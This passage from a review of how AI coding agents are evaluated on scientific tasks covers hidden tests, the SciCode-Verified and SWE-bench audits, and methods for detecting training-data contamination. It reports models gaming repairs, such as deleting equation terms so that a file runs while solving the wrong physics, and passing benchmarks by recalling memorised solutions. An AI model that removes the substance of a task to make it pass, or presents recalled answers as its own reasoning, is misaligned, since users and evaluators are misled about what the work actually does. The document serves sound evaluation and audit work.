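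The agents' own programs did better. For two families of equations, all 30 programs that passed the original task also passed every changed version. These tasks had no closed-form solution for the agent to recover.

Rerunning a program on changed data can also settle cases that experts cannot settle by reading the code. Two specialists in numerical methods read 90 programs with tangled logic and agreed that 42 did not really solve the equation. Tests on changed data showed that all 90 did compute their answers, but 28 worked only on problems that shared some feature with the original, such as one vector component always being half the other. Linghu and Wang count these 28 as valid solvers for the task as set. An evaluator interested in general physical reasoning should report them separately.

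A test's tolerance, the largest error it accepts, matters as much as its inputs. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), a set of 645 equation-solving tasks, checks in order that a program runs, is accurate, and is fast enough. It sets the accuracy limit for each task at ten times the error of a baseline solver, with a minimum of one part in a million. This allows for different numerical methods but can let small physical errors through. If the baseline is off by 0.1%, a submission can be off by 1% and still pass. In the heat example, that limit would accept a diffusivity of 0.101 in place of 0.1.

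In *GPUPhysBench*, Sun, He and colleagues (2026) give agents 50 tasks that involve writing fast simulations of fluids, solids and grains for graphics processors. They set each tolerance above the rounding differences between correct programs and well below the effect of a plausible mistake, such as a missing term or a reversed sign. They also measure error in the quantity that the program is supposed to change. If a particle at position 100 should move by 0.01 and stays still, its position is wrong by only 0.01%, but its displacement is wrong by 100%.

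The hidden inputs in *GPUPhysBench* use new starting conditions and, for some tasks, new shapes or coefficients. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still passed all 50 tasks. But the prompts prescribe the equations, the numerical method and the boundary conditions. Passing is therefore good evidence that the agents can implement a method they are given, but even with stricter tests it would be weak evidence that they could have worked out the physics themselves.

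### Rebuilding the equation from the input file

An evaluator can sometimes check the equation directly instead of inferring it from the output. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* with MooseBench, a set of 220 physics problems described in ordinary technical language. The problems cover heat flow, elastic and plastic deformation, flow through porous materials, and the growth of phases inside a material. The model must write an input file for MOOSE, an open-source program that solves such problems by dividing an object into small elements.

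A MOOSE input file is a list of named blocks. Each "kernel" block adds a term to the equation: `TimeDerivative` adds change over time, for example, and `HeatConduction` adds the spread of heat. Other blocks set the boundary conditions, the starting state and the material properties. Because each block has a fixed mathematical meaning, software can rebuild the equation without running the simulation:

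1. It looks up each kernel in a table that lists the type of term it adds. The table covers 762 of the 766 terms in the reference files.
2. It collects the boundary conditions, starting values and coefficients, and notes whether the problem changes over time.
3. It matches variables by the terms that act on them, so calling temperature `T` or `temp` makes no difference.
4. It compares the result with the equation rebuilt in the same way from an expert's input file.

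The comparison gives an Intent Fidelity Score, or IFS:

IFS = 1 − (Σ wⱼfⱼ) / (Σ wⱼ)

Here fⱼ is 1 if check j fails and 0 if it passes, and wⱼ is the weight experts chose for that check. A missing time derivative has a weight of 4, a wrong main term 3, a wrong type of boundary condition 2, a wrong value 1, and a missing source 0.7.

In a simplified version of the heat problem, the checks and their weights might be the time derivative (4), the diffusion term (3), two boundary conditions (2 each), the starting state (2) and the diffusivity (1). The weights add up to 14. A file without the time derivative would score 1 − 4/14, or 0.71, and one with the wrong diffusivity would score 1 − 1/14, or 0.93. Song and colleagues use 0.85 as the cutoff for acceptable physics, so the fault in the first heat program would not be enough to put it below the cutoff.

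### Programs that run and solve the wrong problem

Song and colleagues first let each model repair its files using error messages from MOOSE and a tool that filled in routine settings. They compared this with a second method that gave the model a list of mismatches in the rebuilt equation. The list came from comparing the file with the model's own summary of the task, so it did not reveal the expert's answer.

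| Model and feedback | Ran | Ran, IFS at least 0.85 | Ran, IFS below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, error messages | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, equation mismatches | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4, error messages | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4, equation mismatches | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, error messages | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, equation mismatches | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

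After repair based only on error messages, 39 to 40% of the 220 cases ran but solved the wrong physics, which is about half of those that ran. Stronger models have come out since, so the percentages may now be lower, but the result shows that a successful run is weak evidence of correct physics.

One cause is that deleting a block is an easy way to remove an error. In an elasticity problem, a model's file used a material property without defining it. Asked to fix the file, the model removed the terms for the internal forces, and the score fell from 0.61 to 0. Other mistakes occur without a repair step. In one example, the right side of an object should have cooled by convection, losing heat in proportion to how far it was above 20 degrees, but the file fixed that side at 20 degrees. The simulation ran normally, but with an error of about 80 degrees near the boundary.

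In another case, a model correctly summarised a problem in which one substance produces another. When it had to write the file directly, without that summary, it left out the term that links the two substances. Song and colleagues call this a "comprehension–generation gap". A correct explanation is therefore not enough evidence that the code is correct.

The 39 to 40% figure depends on two definitions. A file counts as having run if MOOSE finishes without an error, if the solver starts before the first error, or if no error appears within two seconds. Some simulations counted as having run may therefore never have finished. "Wrong physics" means an IFS below 0.85, but a file above the cutoff can still contain a mistake.

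The score does not cover:

- whether the grid is fine enough, whether the solver converges or how large the numerical error is
- whether the results agree with measurements
- coefficients that the file sets indirectly through its material properties
- custom terms that are missing from the lookup table

The coefficients are the most serious omission. Song and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into 30 correct simulations, and every altered simulation still converged. The score detected the structural errors, but some files with wrong coefficients scored close to 1 even though their results were clearly wrong. A second score, which compares material properties and coefficients, found 32 such suspect files among the 176 it could assess. Running the heat example at D = 0.2 would catch the same kind of error, so the two approaches complement each other.

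Rebuilding an equation is also practical only where the software's mathematics is written out explicitly. The researchers extended the method to four other equation-solving tools, but it would need a different design for OpenFOAM, a widely used fluid simulator whose input does not list the terms in this form. In most of the repositories in *AInsteinBench*, the physics is spread through ordinary code, so evaluators have to test how the code behaves.

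### Hidden tests in real repositories

SWE-bench Science, the set of 119 repair tasks from August 2026, tests behaviour in this way. When building it, Xu and colleagues dropped fixes that were too simple or whose solutions had leaked. For the rest they confirmed that the fault came from the algorithm and not from the software environment. They then wrote hidden tests for three kinds of task:

| Task | Number | What the hidden tests vary |
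|---|---|---|
| Repair a known bug | 52 | Data scale, boundary parameters, order of the inputs |
| Find the cause of a puzzling scientific result | 49 | Parameter scale, physical topology, coordinate order, boundary conditions |
| Connect parts of a larger program | 18 | Route through the code, leftover state from earlier runs |

Topology here means how the parts of a system connect, such as which atoms bond to which. The tests also look for hard-coded answers.

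Many of the tasks centre on an invariant. In one chemistry task, renumbering the atoms must not change the symmetry of a reaction. In an astronomy task, the total light in an image must stay the same when the program redraws it on a new grid. In a battery model, the treatment of flow between cells must remain correct when the mesh changes. In a mathematics task, differentiating the integral that the program returns must give back the original function. An agent that repairs only the reported example is likely to fail tests of these properties.

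Claude Opus 5's public score of 96.64% and its Pass@1 of 47.90% are not directly comparable, because only the public score includes partial credit. An agent that passed nine out of ten hidden tests on every task would average 90% on the hidden tests but have a Pass@1 of zero.

The drop from the public mean to the hidden mean of 75.11% accounts for 21.5 of the 48.7 points between the two headline figures. The other 27.2 points, between the hidden mean and Pass@1, come from Pass@1's stricter scoring rule. The choice of rule can also change the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol had a hidden mean of 75.57%, slightly higher than Claude Opus 5's, but solved fewer of the tasks (40.34%).

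The hidden mean also gives partial credit for tests that the code already passed before the agent changed it. Claude Opus 5 kept 97.37% of those tests passing and fixed 68.60% of the tests that had been failing, so the second figure is a better measure of its repairs.

Still, the patches that failed under the strict rule were not all nearly perfect. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on each of the 57 tasks it solved, and its mean over all 119 tasks was 75.11%. It must therefore have passed an average of about 52% of the hidden tests in the 62 tasks it failed.

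Newer agents may do better. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that the model beat the experts' programs in an evaluation with hidden tests. The agents had up to 12 hours to improve programs that already worked, so we can't infer from this result how the model would score on SWE-bench Science.

### How much of the gap concerns science

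A hidden test could fail because of bad physics or ordinary programming trouble. Xu and colleagues assigned causes to the failed attempts, which help to separate the two. In the table below, "knowledge" means that the repair used a wrong scientific definition or concept. "Generalisation" means that it handled only the observed case, like the solver that works only at D = 0.1. "Surface repair" means that it treated the visible symptom without finding the cause. "Integration" means that it fixed one part of the program but left other parts inconsistent or incomplete.

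| Agent | Pass@1 | Knowledge | Generalisation | Surface repair | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.90% | 24 | 11 | 2 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.02% | 15 | 23 | 12 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.34% | 18 | 19 | 13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 23.53% | 23 | 6 | 14 | 48 |

Claude Opus 5 also had four attempts that did not complete the run or the evaluation. Of its other 58 failures, 35 (60%) were failures of knowledge or generalisation. The gap between the headline figures is also 58 tasks, since 96.64% of 119 is 115 and the agent solved 57. If these are the same 58 tasks, scientific failures account for about 29 of the 49 percentage points and integration failures for about 18.

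Across all eight agents, knowledge and generalisation account for 330 of 639 failures, or 52%. The share varies widely and is only 32% for DeepSeek-V4-flash, which failed mostly on integration. A low Pass@1 on a scientific benchmark can therefore reflect weak software engineering as much as weak science.

The counts are also less exact than they look. Each failure has only one label, but a patch can go wrong in several ways, and some integration failures involve a physical quantity that two modules should have treated alike. The knowledge label doesn't mean that more information would have fixed the patch, since adding scientific explanations raised one agent's Pass@1 and lowered another's. Some failures may not be the agent's fault. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), a survey, points out that a wrong reference solution, an unstable tolerance or a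 flawed test condition can distort comparisons between solvers.

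## Auditing the benchmark before blaming the model

Flaws in a benchmark can make a competent model look as if it lacks domain reasoning. In August 2026, a group of researchers corrected SciCode, a well-known test of scientific programming, and most of the leading models' failures on it disappeared.

### SciCode and its plateau

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) contains 80 problems from mathematics and the natural sciences, most of them taken from scripts scientists wrote for their own research. Each problem is split into steps, and the model writes a Python function for each step. In a problem about neutron stars, for example, the early functions convert pressure to density, and the later ones work outwards from the centre of the star to its surface. The tests compare each function's output with a stored reference answer or a known scientific result, and a problem counts as solved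 only if every step passes. The model works from a prompt and doesn't explore a repository, so *SciCode* covers only part of what a scientific coding agent does.

Evaluators score models on 65 of the benchmark's problems, and the best model in 2024 solved three of them. By July 2026 the leading models on a public leaderboard passed between 53% and 60% of the steps within problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol only tied its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Either scientific programming had become a barrier for these models or something was wrong with the benchmark.

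Tian and colleagues checked their problems before release. At least two scientists from the relevant field reviewed each one, and a scientist from another field looked for missing information. They also examined GPT-4's attempted solutions for wrong code that the tests had accepted.

### What the experts found

Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, reviewed all 65 problems again. One domain expert audited each problem, and a second tried to reproduce every defect and to refute every proposed fix. They found 263 defects, corrected 262, and dropped one problem, about focusing a laser beam, because its description did not lead to a unique answer.

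Of the 262 corrected defects, 192 could make a correct solution fail and eight let wrong solutions pass. Hu and colleagues class the other 62, such as spelling mistakes, as neutral. Those 192 defects affected 58 of the 64 remaining problems, and 150 of them required knowledge of the physics or mathematics to recognise, so an ordinary proofreader would have missed most of them.

Hu and colleagues classify 177 of the 262 as scientific:

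| Scientific defect | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated convention | 77 | The prompt does not say whether numbering starts at 0 or 1 |
| Wrong formula or reference answer | 33 | A sign error in a formula for rotations |
| Test tied to particular random numbers | 22 | A simulation must reproduce one exact random path |
| Test that cannot tell right from wrong | 14 | The chosen input makes the important term zero |
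| Tolerance too tight | 13 | Two methods must agree to one part in 10¹⁵ |
| Description contradicts the reference answer | 9 | The text excludes a boundary that the answer includes |
| Reference answer that cannot be reproduced | 9 | No standard method gives the stored value |

One problem requires finding the allowed energies of a quantum particle on a spring. In the units used, the lowest is exactly 1. The program tries a series of energies and checks for a change in the number of times the particle's wave crosses zero. The reference solution stored the first trial energy after the change, about 1.0289, and did not refine it. The prompt did not include an instruction to stop there, so a model that continued the search and returned the more accurate value, 1.0000, was marked wrong.

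The neutron star problem has an error in its background text. A thin shell at radius r has volume 4πr² dr, so the mass m inside the star grows as

dm/dr = 4πr²μ

where μ is the density. The text printed r³ instead of r². The units expose the mistake, because r³μ is a mass and dm/dr must be a mass per unit length. The reference code used r². A model that followed the text would therefore fail, while one that checked the physics could pass. As with the Misner wormhole, the failure could come from trusting the supplied formula, so it says little about whether the model could have derived the right one.

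### Two opposite errors

Tests can reject valid science, as in the spring problem, or accept invalid science. SciCode's hydrogen atom problem has an example of the second error. The model must write a function for the equation

u″ = (l(l+1)/r² − 2Z/r − E)u

Here u describes the electron's wave at distance r from the nucleus, Z is the nuclear charge, E is the energy and l is the angular momentum. All three original tests set u to zero, which makes the right side zero whatever the other values are, so a function that always returned zero for u″ passed all three, though it contained nothing about hydrogen. Hu and colleagues fixed this by setting u to 1 in one test.

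Suppose a model's code is correct on a share p of tasks. The tests reject a share a of the correct programs and accept a share b of the wrong ones. The observed pass rate is then

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

When a benchmark's tests are faulty, the score alone cannot distinguish a model that is right 90% of the time from one that is right half the time. The first scores 60% if the tests reject a third of its correct programs, and the second also scores 60% if the tests accept a fifth of its wrong ones.

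Tests that reject scientifically valid code make domain reasoning look rarer than it is. They also make passes harder to interpret, because a model that has seen the reference solution can reproduce the unstated conventions the tests require. Other tests accept scientifically invalid code, giving credit to solutions that may contain no physics.

Both errors matter more when evaluators alter a task to see whether the agent adapts, because the altered task needs a new reference answer. If that answer is wrong, a correct agent will pass the old version and fail the new one, just as an agent that matches familiar code would.

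The count of eight lenient defects is probably too low. In a task about light absorption in a semiconductor, two of the three expected values were zero and the third was about 10⁻²⁷. The test ignored differences smaller than 10⁻⁸, so a program that returned zero every time passed, but Hu and colleagues' log lists the test as too strict. Lenient tests are also harder to notice, since people tend to investigate surprising failures but not passes.

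### Scores before and after correction

Hu and colleagues ran twelve models on the original and corrected versions, both times with expert-written background in the prompt. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Steps, original | Steps, corrected | Whole problems, original | Whole problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
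| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |

Whole-problem scores rose the most because one bad step can fail an otherwise correct problem. The rankings also changed, with Seed 2.1 Pro falling from first to sixth on whole problems and Gemini 3.5 Flash rising from joint ninth to third. The original order was not very informative, since eleven of the twelve models solved between 10 and 17 problems and most scores come from a single run.

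Hu and colleagues say the correction also made it easier to tell models apart. The range of scores across the twelve models did widen for whole problems, from 17 to 23 percentage points, but it stayed at about 15 for individual steps.

The improvement came from corrections to both the prompts and the tests. To separate the two effects, Hu and colleagues regraded the models' original code with the corrected tests. GPT-5.5's total rose from 160 steps to 200. When it wrote new code from the corrected prompts, it passed 273. The corrected tests therefore explain 40 of the 113 extra passes, or 35%. For the other three models with this comparison, the share was between 20% and 27%. These shares are somewhat too low because the corrected tests call some functions differently, and the old code could not run in those cases.

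The rest of the gain comes from a mix of clearer prompts and random variation between runs. Hu and colleagues say that their corrections preserve the scientific difficulty, but some of the missing specifications they supplied were formulas. In a simulation of a liquid, for example, the original prompt asked for an energy corrected for distant particles without giving the correction formula. Supplying it removes an ambiguity, but also means the model no longer has to derive it.

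Regrading the same code raised GPT-5.5's count of solved problems from 13 to 25, which is the strongest evidence that the benchmark was at fault. The corrected scores show that the models can implement well-specified science when an expert explains the background, but they are much weaker evidence that the models could work out the science themselves.

All the reviewers were co-authors of the paper, so an outside audit might classify some defects differently. But the errors in the formulas above are easy to verify. Flawed tests can also mislead other research that relies on them. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) used SciCode's tests to decide which programs were defective and acknowledges that some of those programs may have been correct.

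### OpenAI's audits of software benchmarks

OpenAI found similar problems in two benchmarks of ordinary software repairs. Three experts had reviewed each of the 500 tasks in one of them, SWE-bench Verified, before its release in 2024. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

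That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks likely to have problems. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working repair failed if the function had another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that nobody had asked for.

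Later scores on SWE-bench Verified are hard to reconcile with these flaws. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026, which leaves 15 failures. Even if all 15 were on flawed tasks, the system must have passed about 67 of the roughly 82 flawed tasks. It may have guessed the unstated details, or it may have seen the answers, since OpenAI found that models had memorised some of the solutions.

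OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks:

- AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. They judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
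- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that had passed the filter, so any flaws there would add to the total. The engineers also noticed lenient tests more often than the agents did. They named weak test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, while the agents gave that label to 4.1%.

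These percentages are for software tasks and don't measure how many tasks in a scientific benchmark are flawed. But the same causes can affect scientific benchmarks, because benchmarks such as *AInsteinBench* also use pull requests and tests that developers wrote for a particular fix.

### An audit procedure

The three audits suggest the following procedure for a scientific benchmark:

1. Choose the reviewers. Each task needs at least two experts in its field who did not help build the benchmark, plus a software engineer to check the environment. A larger group of engineers would not replace the experts, given how many of SciCode's defects required scientific knowledge to detect.

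2. Control what they see. Start with only the description and code that the agent receives, and ask each expert to write down what a correct answer must satisfy. Then show them the tests and the reference solution, and finally the agents' attempts with the model names removed. OpenAI's engineers on the SWE-bench Pro audit also judged each task before reading the automated analysis. Experts who see the reference solution first may not notice that the prompt left out a convention.

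3. Test the tests in both directions. Write at least two correct solutions that use different methods, and confirm that both pass. Then write several wrong ones, including one that returns zero, and confirm that they fail.

4. Settle disagreements with evidence. Record each reviewer's verdict before they discuss it, and report how often they agreed. Hu and colleagues could not report this because their second expert checked the first one's findings instead of auditing independently. If the verdicts differ, a third expert should try to reproduce the alleged defect by running code. If the experts still cannot agree on the correct answer, rewrite the task or drop it.

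5. Recheck every task that all strong models fail. First run the reference solution in a fresh environment. In one SciCode problem, every step failed under an older setup because a plotting library was missing. Check the time limit as well. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records an increase in SciCode's limit from 60 to 300 seconds in September 2026, because the shorter limit had failed slow but correct code. Then ask an expert to solve the task from the description alone, and compare the result with the reference answer and with any invariants or known limiting cases.

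6. Compare the failed answers with each other. If several models give the same answer and it differs from the reference, the reference may be wrong. Agreement does not prove this, though. In one corrected SciCode problem, the prompt specified an unusual form of a finite element method. Without the expert background, three models all replaced it with the textbook form. That shared failure was a real one, and it is what we would expect from models that match a familiar template.

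7. Audit a random sample of passes too. An audit that looks only at failures will mostly find tests that are too strict, so its corrections will tend to raise scores.

8. Grade the saved code again before running the models on corrected prompts. Publish both results, along with the reason for each change, so that readers can see how much of any improvement came from the grading.

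## Checking whether the model has seen the answer

Once the tests are sound, a pass means that the agent's code works. But the fix may have been in the model's training data, or the agent may have found it online during the test. Both are forms of contamination. Evaluators can check for contamination in five ways, listed roughly from least to most effort: search the training data, compare old tasks with new ones, compare the agent's patch with the reference solution, question the model about the task, or write new, unpublished tasks.

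### Searching the training data

For anyone who holds the training data, the cheapest check is a text search. The usual method cuts a benchmark task and its solution into overlapping sequences of 13 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, and looks for the same sequences in the training data. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), which describes how its developers trained a coding model, scores each pair of a benchmark item e and a training document x:

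leakage ratio = |Gₑ ∩ Gₓ| / |Gₑ|

Gₑ and Gₓ are the sets of 13-token sequences in each text, so the ratio is the share of the benchmark item's sequences that also appear in the document. A ratio near 1 is strong evidence that the training data contains the item. A low ratio is weaker evidence that the item is absent, because changing a single token alters up to 13 sequences, and a copy with new variable names can go undetected. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which a fairly small model reached GPT-4's level after training on rephrased test items, which these filters miss.

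Repositories need a broader search because developers copy code between projects. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) compares digital fingerprints of whole files and removes training examples that share a 15-token sequence with a reference solution or closely resemble a benchmark description. The ten most similar pairs of training and test examples shared only common coding idioms and library patterns. The paper takes this as a sign that its model generalised rather than memorised. This result is less reassuring for an evaluator testing domain reasoning, because common idioms are what an agent needs to match a template.

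Matching task names is weaker still. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) found no task names in common between its training data and SWE-bench Verified, but its sources label tasks in different formats, so the names could not have matched even for identical tasks. It therefore screened by repository and found that only one of the benchmark's 12 repositories, Flask, appeared in the training data, with different pull requests.

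Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so outside evaluators need indirect evidence. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, first measured the scale of the problem in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of training code. It contained between 62% and 79% of the fixes in each of six bug-repair benchmarks. For models with secret training data, they use two steps:

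1. **Look for the repository.** They choose code snippets that recur within the repository, hide a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context, and ask the model to continue the text. Suppose a model that had never seen the repository would guess right 10% of the time. It would get at least 6 out of 20 right with a probability of only 0.011, so a score that high suggests the repository was in the training data.
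2. **Look for the fix.** They take the last public version of the repository before the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. If the fix or equivalent code is still there, they count the task as contaminated.

On three open models with known training data, this method separated contaminated tasks from clean ones well. Four older methods, which rely on the probabilities a model assigns to text, did little better than chance.

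Wu and colleagues then applied it to SWE-bench Verified, where it flagged 326 of the 500 tasks for the leading system at the time. The system solved 78.8% of all the tasks and 74.7% of the 174 unflagged ones, a relative drop of 5.2%. On tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours, the pass rate fell from 45% to 36%. Only 25 of these longer tasks were unflagged, though, so solving two more would have nearly closed the gap.

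The relative drop was 42.5% for a system from 2023, and Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better. However, the gap would also shrink if newer models had seen some of the fixes that the method counts as clean. Its second step assumes that models learn from finished code, but some developers also train on pull requests, so a newer model may have seen fixes that the maintainers later rewrote.

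A project's popularity is an even rougher guide to whether a model has seen its code. *The Recall Trap* (2026), a study of how to select code for a model to read, used GitHub stars to check whether memorisation explained its results, and found almost no relationship between stars and the size of its effect. The paper calls this "a check, not a proof", because every repository in SWE-bench Verified is popular enough for models to have seen it.

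### Comparing tasks from before and after the cutoff

A model cannot have trained on a fix written after its training cutoff. If its pass rate is much lower on tasks dated after the cutoff than on older tasks, contamination may have raised its score on the older ones. This comparison requires a reliable cutoff date and enough recent tasks, but not access to the training data.

Finding new tasks that are comparable to the old ones is difficult. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.27% of 110 tasks created after its release. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could harder new tasks. It would help to select both sets from the same repositories by the same rules, and to run a second model with a training cutoff after the new tasks were created. If the new tasks are harder, that model should also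 do worse on them, even though it could have seen both sets.

Contamination may also distort comparisons between techniques. Kadam found that several methods for improving the quality of generated code lowered the pass rate on HumanEval+, an older set of short programming problems, by as much as 9.94 points. On programming contests held after every model's cutoff, none of the methods changed correctness by more than the statistical uncertainty. Kadam attributes much of the difference to HumanEval+, which is probably contaminated and on which strong models already score close to the maximum.

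This check can miss contamination because developers report their own cutoff dates, which outsiders usually cannot verify. When a developer had not published a date, Wu and colleagues assumed the cutoff was three months before the model's release. New repositories can also contain old code. In Wu and colleagues' tests, reused code caused 90.3% of the false alarms in which the first step flagged a repository created after the cutoff. A new pull request in a physics program may similarly add a correction that another program has had for years.

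*SWE-PRBench* (2026), a code review benchmark, tries to avoid pull requests that models have already seen. It uses pull requests from a six-month window, favours less popular projects and GPL-licensed ones, and drops any pull requests that closely resemble known benchmarks. It says these precautions cannot fully eliminate the risk, and recommends that future evaluators use only pull requests merged after each model's cutoff.

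### Comparing the patch with the reference solution

If a model has memorised the reference solution, the agent's patch may look like it. An evaluator needs only the two patches, and can measure their similarity by treating each as a set of added lines, A and B:

Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) runs this check on a benchmark from Scale AI. On tasks that required restructuring code without changing its behaviour, the average similarity was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test-writing tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 averaged between 0.08 and 0.11. Raghavendra and colleagues expected verbatim memory to produce a cluster of scores near 1. They conclude that the agents wrote their solutions independently, but add that this does not prove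 the absence of contamination.

The scores for restructuring indicate more overlap than they may seem to. Two patches of 100 lines each must share about 67 lines to reach 0.51, and 52 lines to reach 0.35. Some of that overlap is not due to memorisation, because 64% of the task descriptions specified the interface that the new code had to have. However, the mean would still be 0.51 if a third of the patches were exact copies and the rest scored 0.27. The check covered only passing attempts, so it would miss a memorised patch that failed.

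Wu and colleagues point out that a patch's similarity to the reference solution can mislead in both directions. A model can work out the same patch from the description, or remember the idea behind a fix and express it in different code. The first problem is severe for small scientific repairs. In the PySCF task about a diamond crystal, the reference solution flips one sign. An agent that derives the correct phase will probably make the same edit as the maintainers, so a perfect match is almost no evidence that the agent remembered the fix.

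*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) instead has the model solve the same task in several separate sessions, on the theory that its answers will vary unless it is recalling them from memory. This method has the same weakness, because a one-sign repair leaves little room for variety. Better evidence comes from details that the physics does not determine, such as an odd variable name, the wording of a comment, an unnecessary step or a shared mistake.

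### Asking the model what it remembers

A recall probe asks a model for details of a task or its solution that are not in the prompt. Chen and colleagues ran one on SWE-bench Verified before testing how agents perform on altered repositories. Human experts split each task description into pieces and ordered them from broad to specific. The model first saw only the task's ID and a few pieces, with no access to the repository, the reference solution or the tests. After each round, the experts checked its answer for correct, task-specific details that had not appeared in the prompt. They then either revealed more of the description or asked the model for more concrete details.

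They sorted the results into four grades:

| Grade | What the model produced |
|---|---|
| No valid recall | Nothing specific to the task beyond the prompt |
| File or symbol recall | The names of affected files, functions or other parts of the code |
| Repair-logic recall | The central idea of the fix |
| Patch or test recall | Actual content from the fix, or specific information about the tests |

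For each model, more than 65% of the 500 tasks (over 325) showed clear evidence of leakage, and more than 18% (over 90) reached the level of patch or test recall.

The 18% figure is the stronger evidence. A programmer can often guess a file name from the description of a bug, especially as the experts reveal more of it, and a model can do the same without remembering anything. According to *Cross-Context Verification*, Liang and colleagues found in 2025 that models named the correct file path up to 76% of the time for files in the benchmark and up to 53% for files outside it. Chen and colleagues describe no such comparison for their probe, so some of the 65% may be correct guesses.

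A model can also remember something about a task and still fail it. GPT 5.1 solved 44.6% of the tasks in the same study, so it must have failed at least a fifth of the 500 tasks despite showing some recall of them. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks that all ten leading systems failed even though the fix was probably in their training data. In 16 of these, the systems edited the wrong part of the code.

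OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had already seen tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received the full task and solution, then had 15 turns to draw task-specific details out of the model being tested, changing its strategy as it went. A separate model graded each reply for contamination, and a further check on the worst cases confirmed that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three tested models reproduced parts of some tasks or solutions.

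The published examples vary in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID. It reproduced details of the task description and the exact change to a rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers. Guesswork is a very unlikely explanation.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code, word for word, from the astronomy library Astropy. The fix deleted those lines, so they were already in the public code before it. This is clear evidence that the model had memorised part of Astropy, but weaker evidence that it had memorised the fix.
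- GPT-5.2 produced the correct early exit for a login function. The hint had already said that the function should not query the database when the username was missing, so a programmer could have guessed much of the answer.

OpenAI also found recall during a model's normal work on tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that the web framework Django had perhaps added this parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2. This is stronger evidence that memory contributed to a pass than a separate probe could provide.

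A probe that fails to elicit the known fix is only weak evidence that the model has not seen it. The model may have memorised the fix but need a different prompt, or it may recognise a solution that it cannot reproduce. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder cases and no complete verbatim solution, which suggests less contamination but does not rule it out.

Recall probes need special care in science because a model can derive some of the answers. A model could give the formula for OpenMM's missing charge correction without having memorized the pull request. An evaluator should ask for details that are hard to derive, such as the names of new variables, the wording of comments or the numbers in the tests. Asking the same questions about OpenMM fixes merged after the model's training cutoff would show how often it gets such details right without having seen them.

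### Writing new tasks and keeping them private

The most expensive option is to have experts write new tasks and keep the solutions private. A model cannot have memorised a task that never left the evaluator's computer. If it still recites the solution, the task has leaked or was less original than the experts thought.

A model may have seen the solution to a task even if the task's description is new. Raghavendra and colleagues had experts write new descriptions for SWE Atlas, but based the restructuring tasks on merged pull requests, so the solutions were already public. They chose projects with GPL licences on the assumption, which may not hold, that developers of commercial models are less likely to train on them.

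Running private tasks on a commercial model sends them to its provider, and publishing examples can put them into later training data. OpenAI recommends protecting published tasks with a password and including canary strings, unique markers that let developers find the text and remove it from their training data.

For some scientific problems, a program can generate new tasks from random numbers. The evaluator publishes one batch and keeps another from the same generator private. Both batches should be equally difficult on average, so if a later model does clearly better on the published batch, it has probably seen those tasks. This avoids the main problem with comparing old and new pull requests, which is that they may differ in difficulty, but the generator has to produce problems that require understanding the science.

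### Finding the answer during the test

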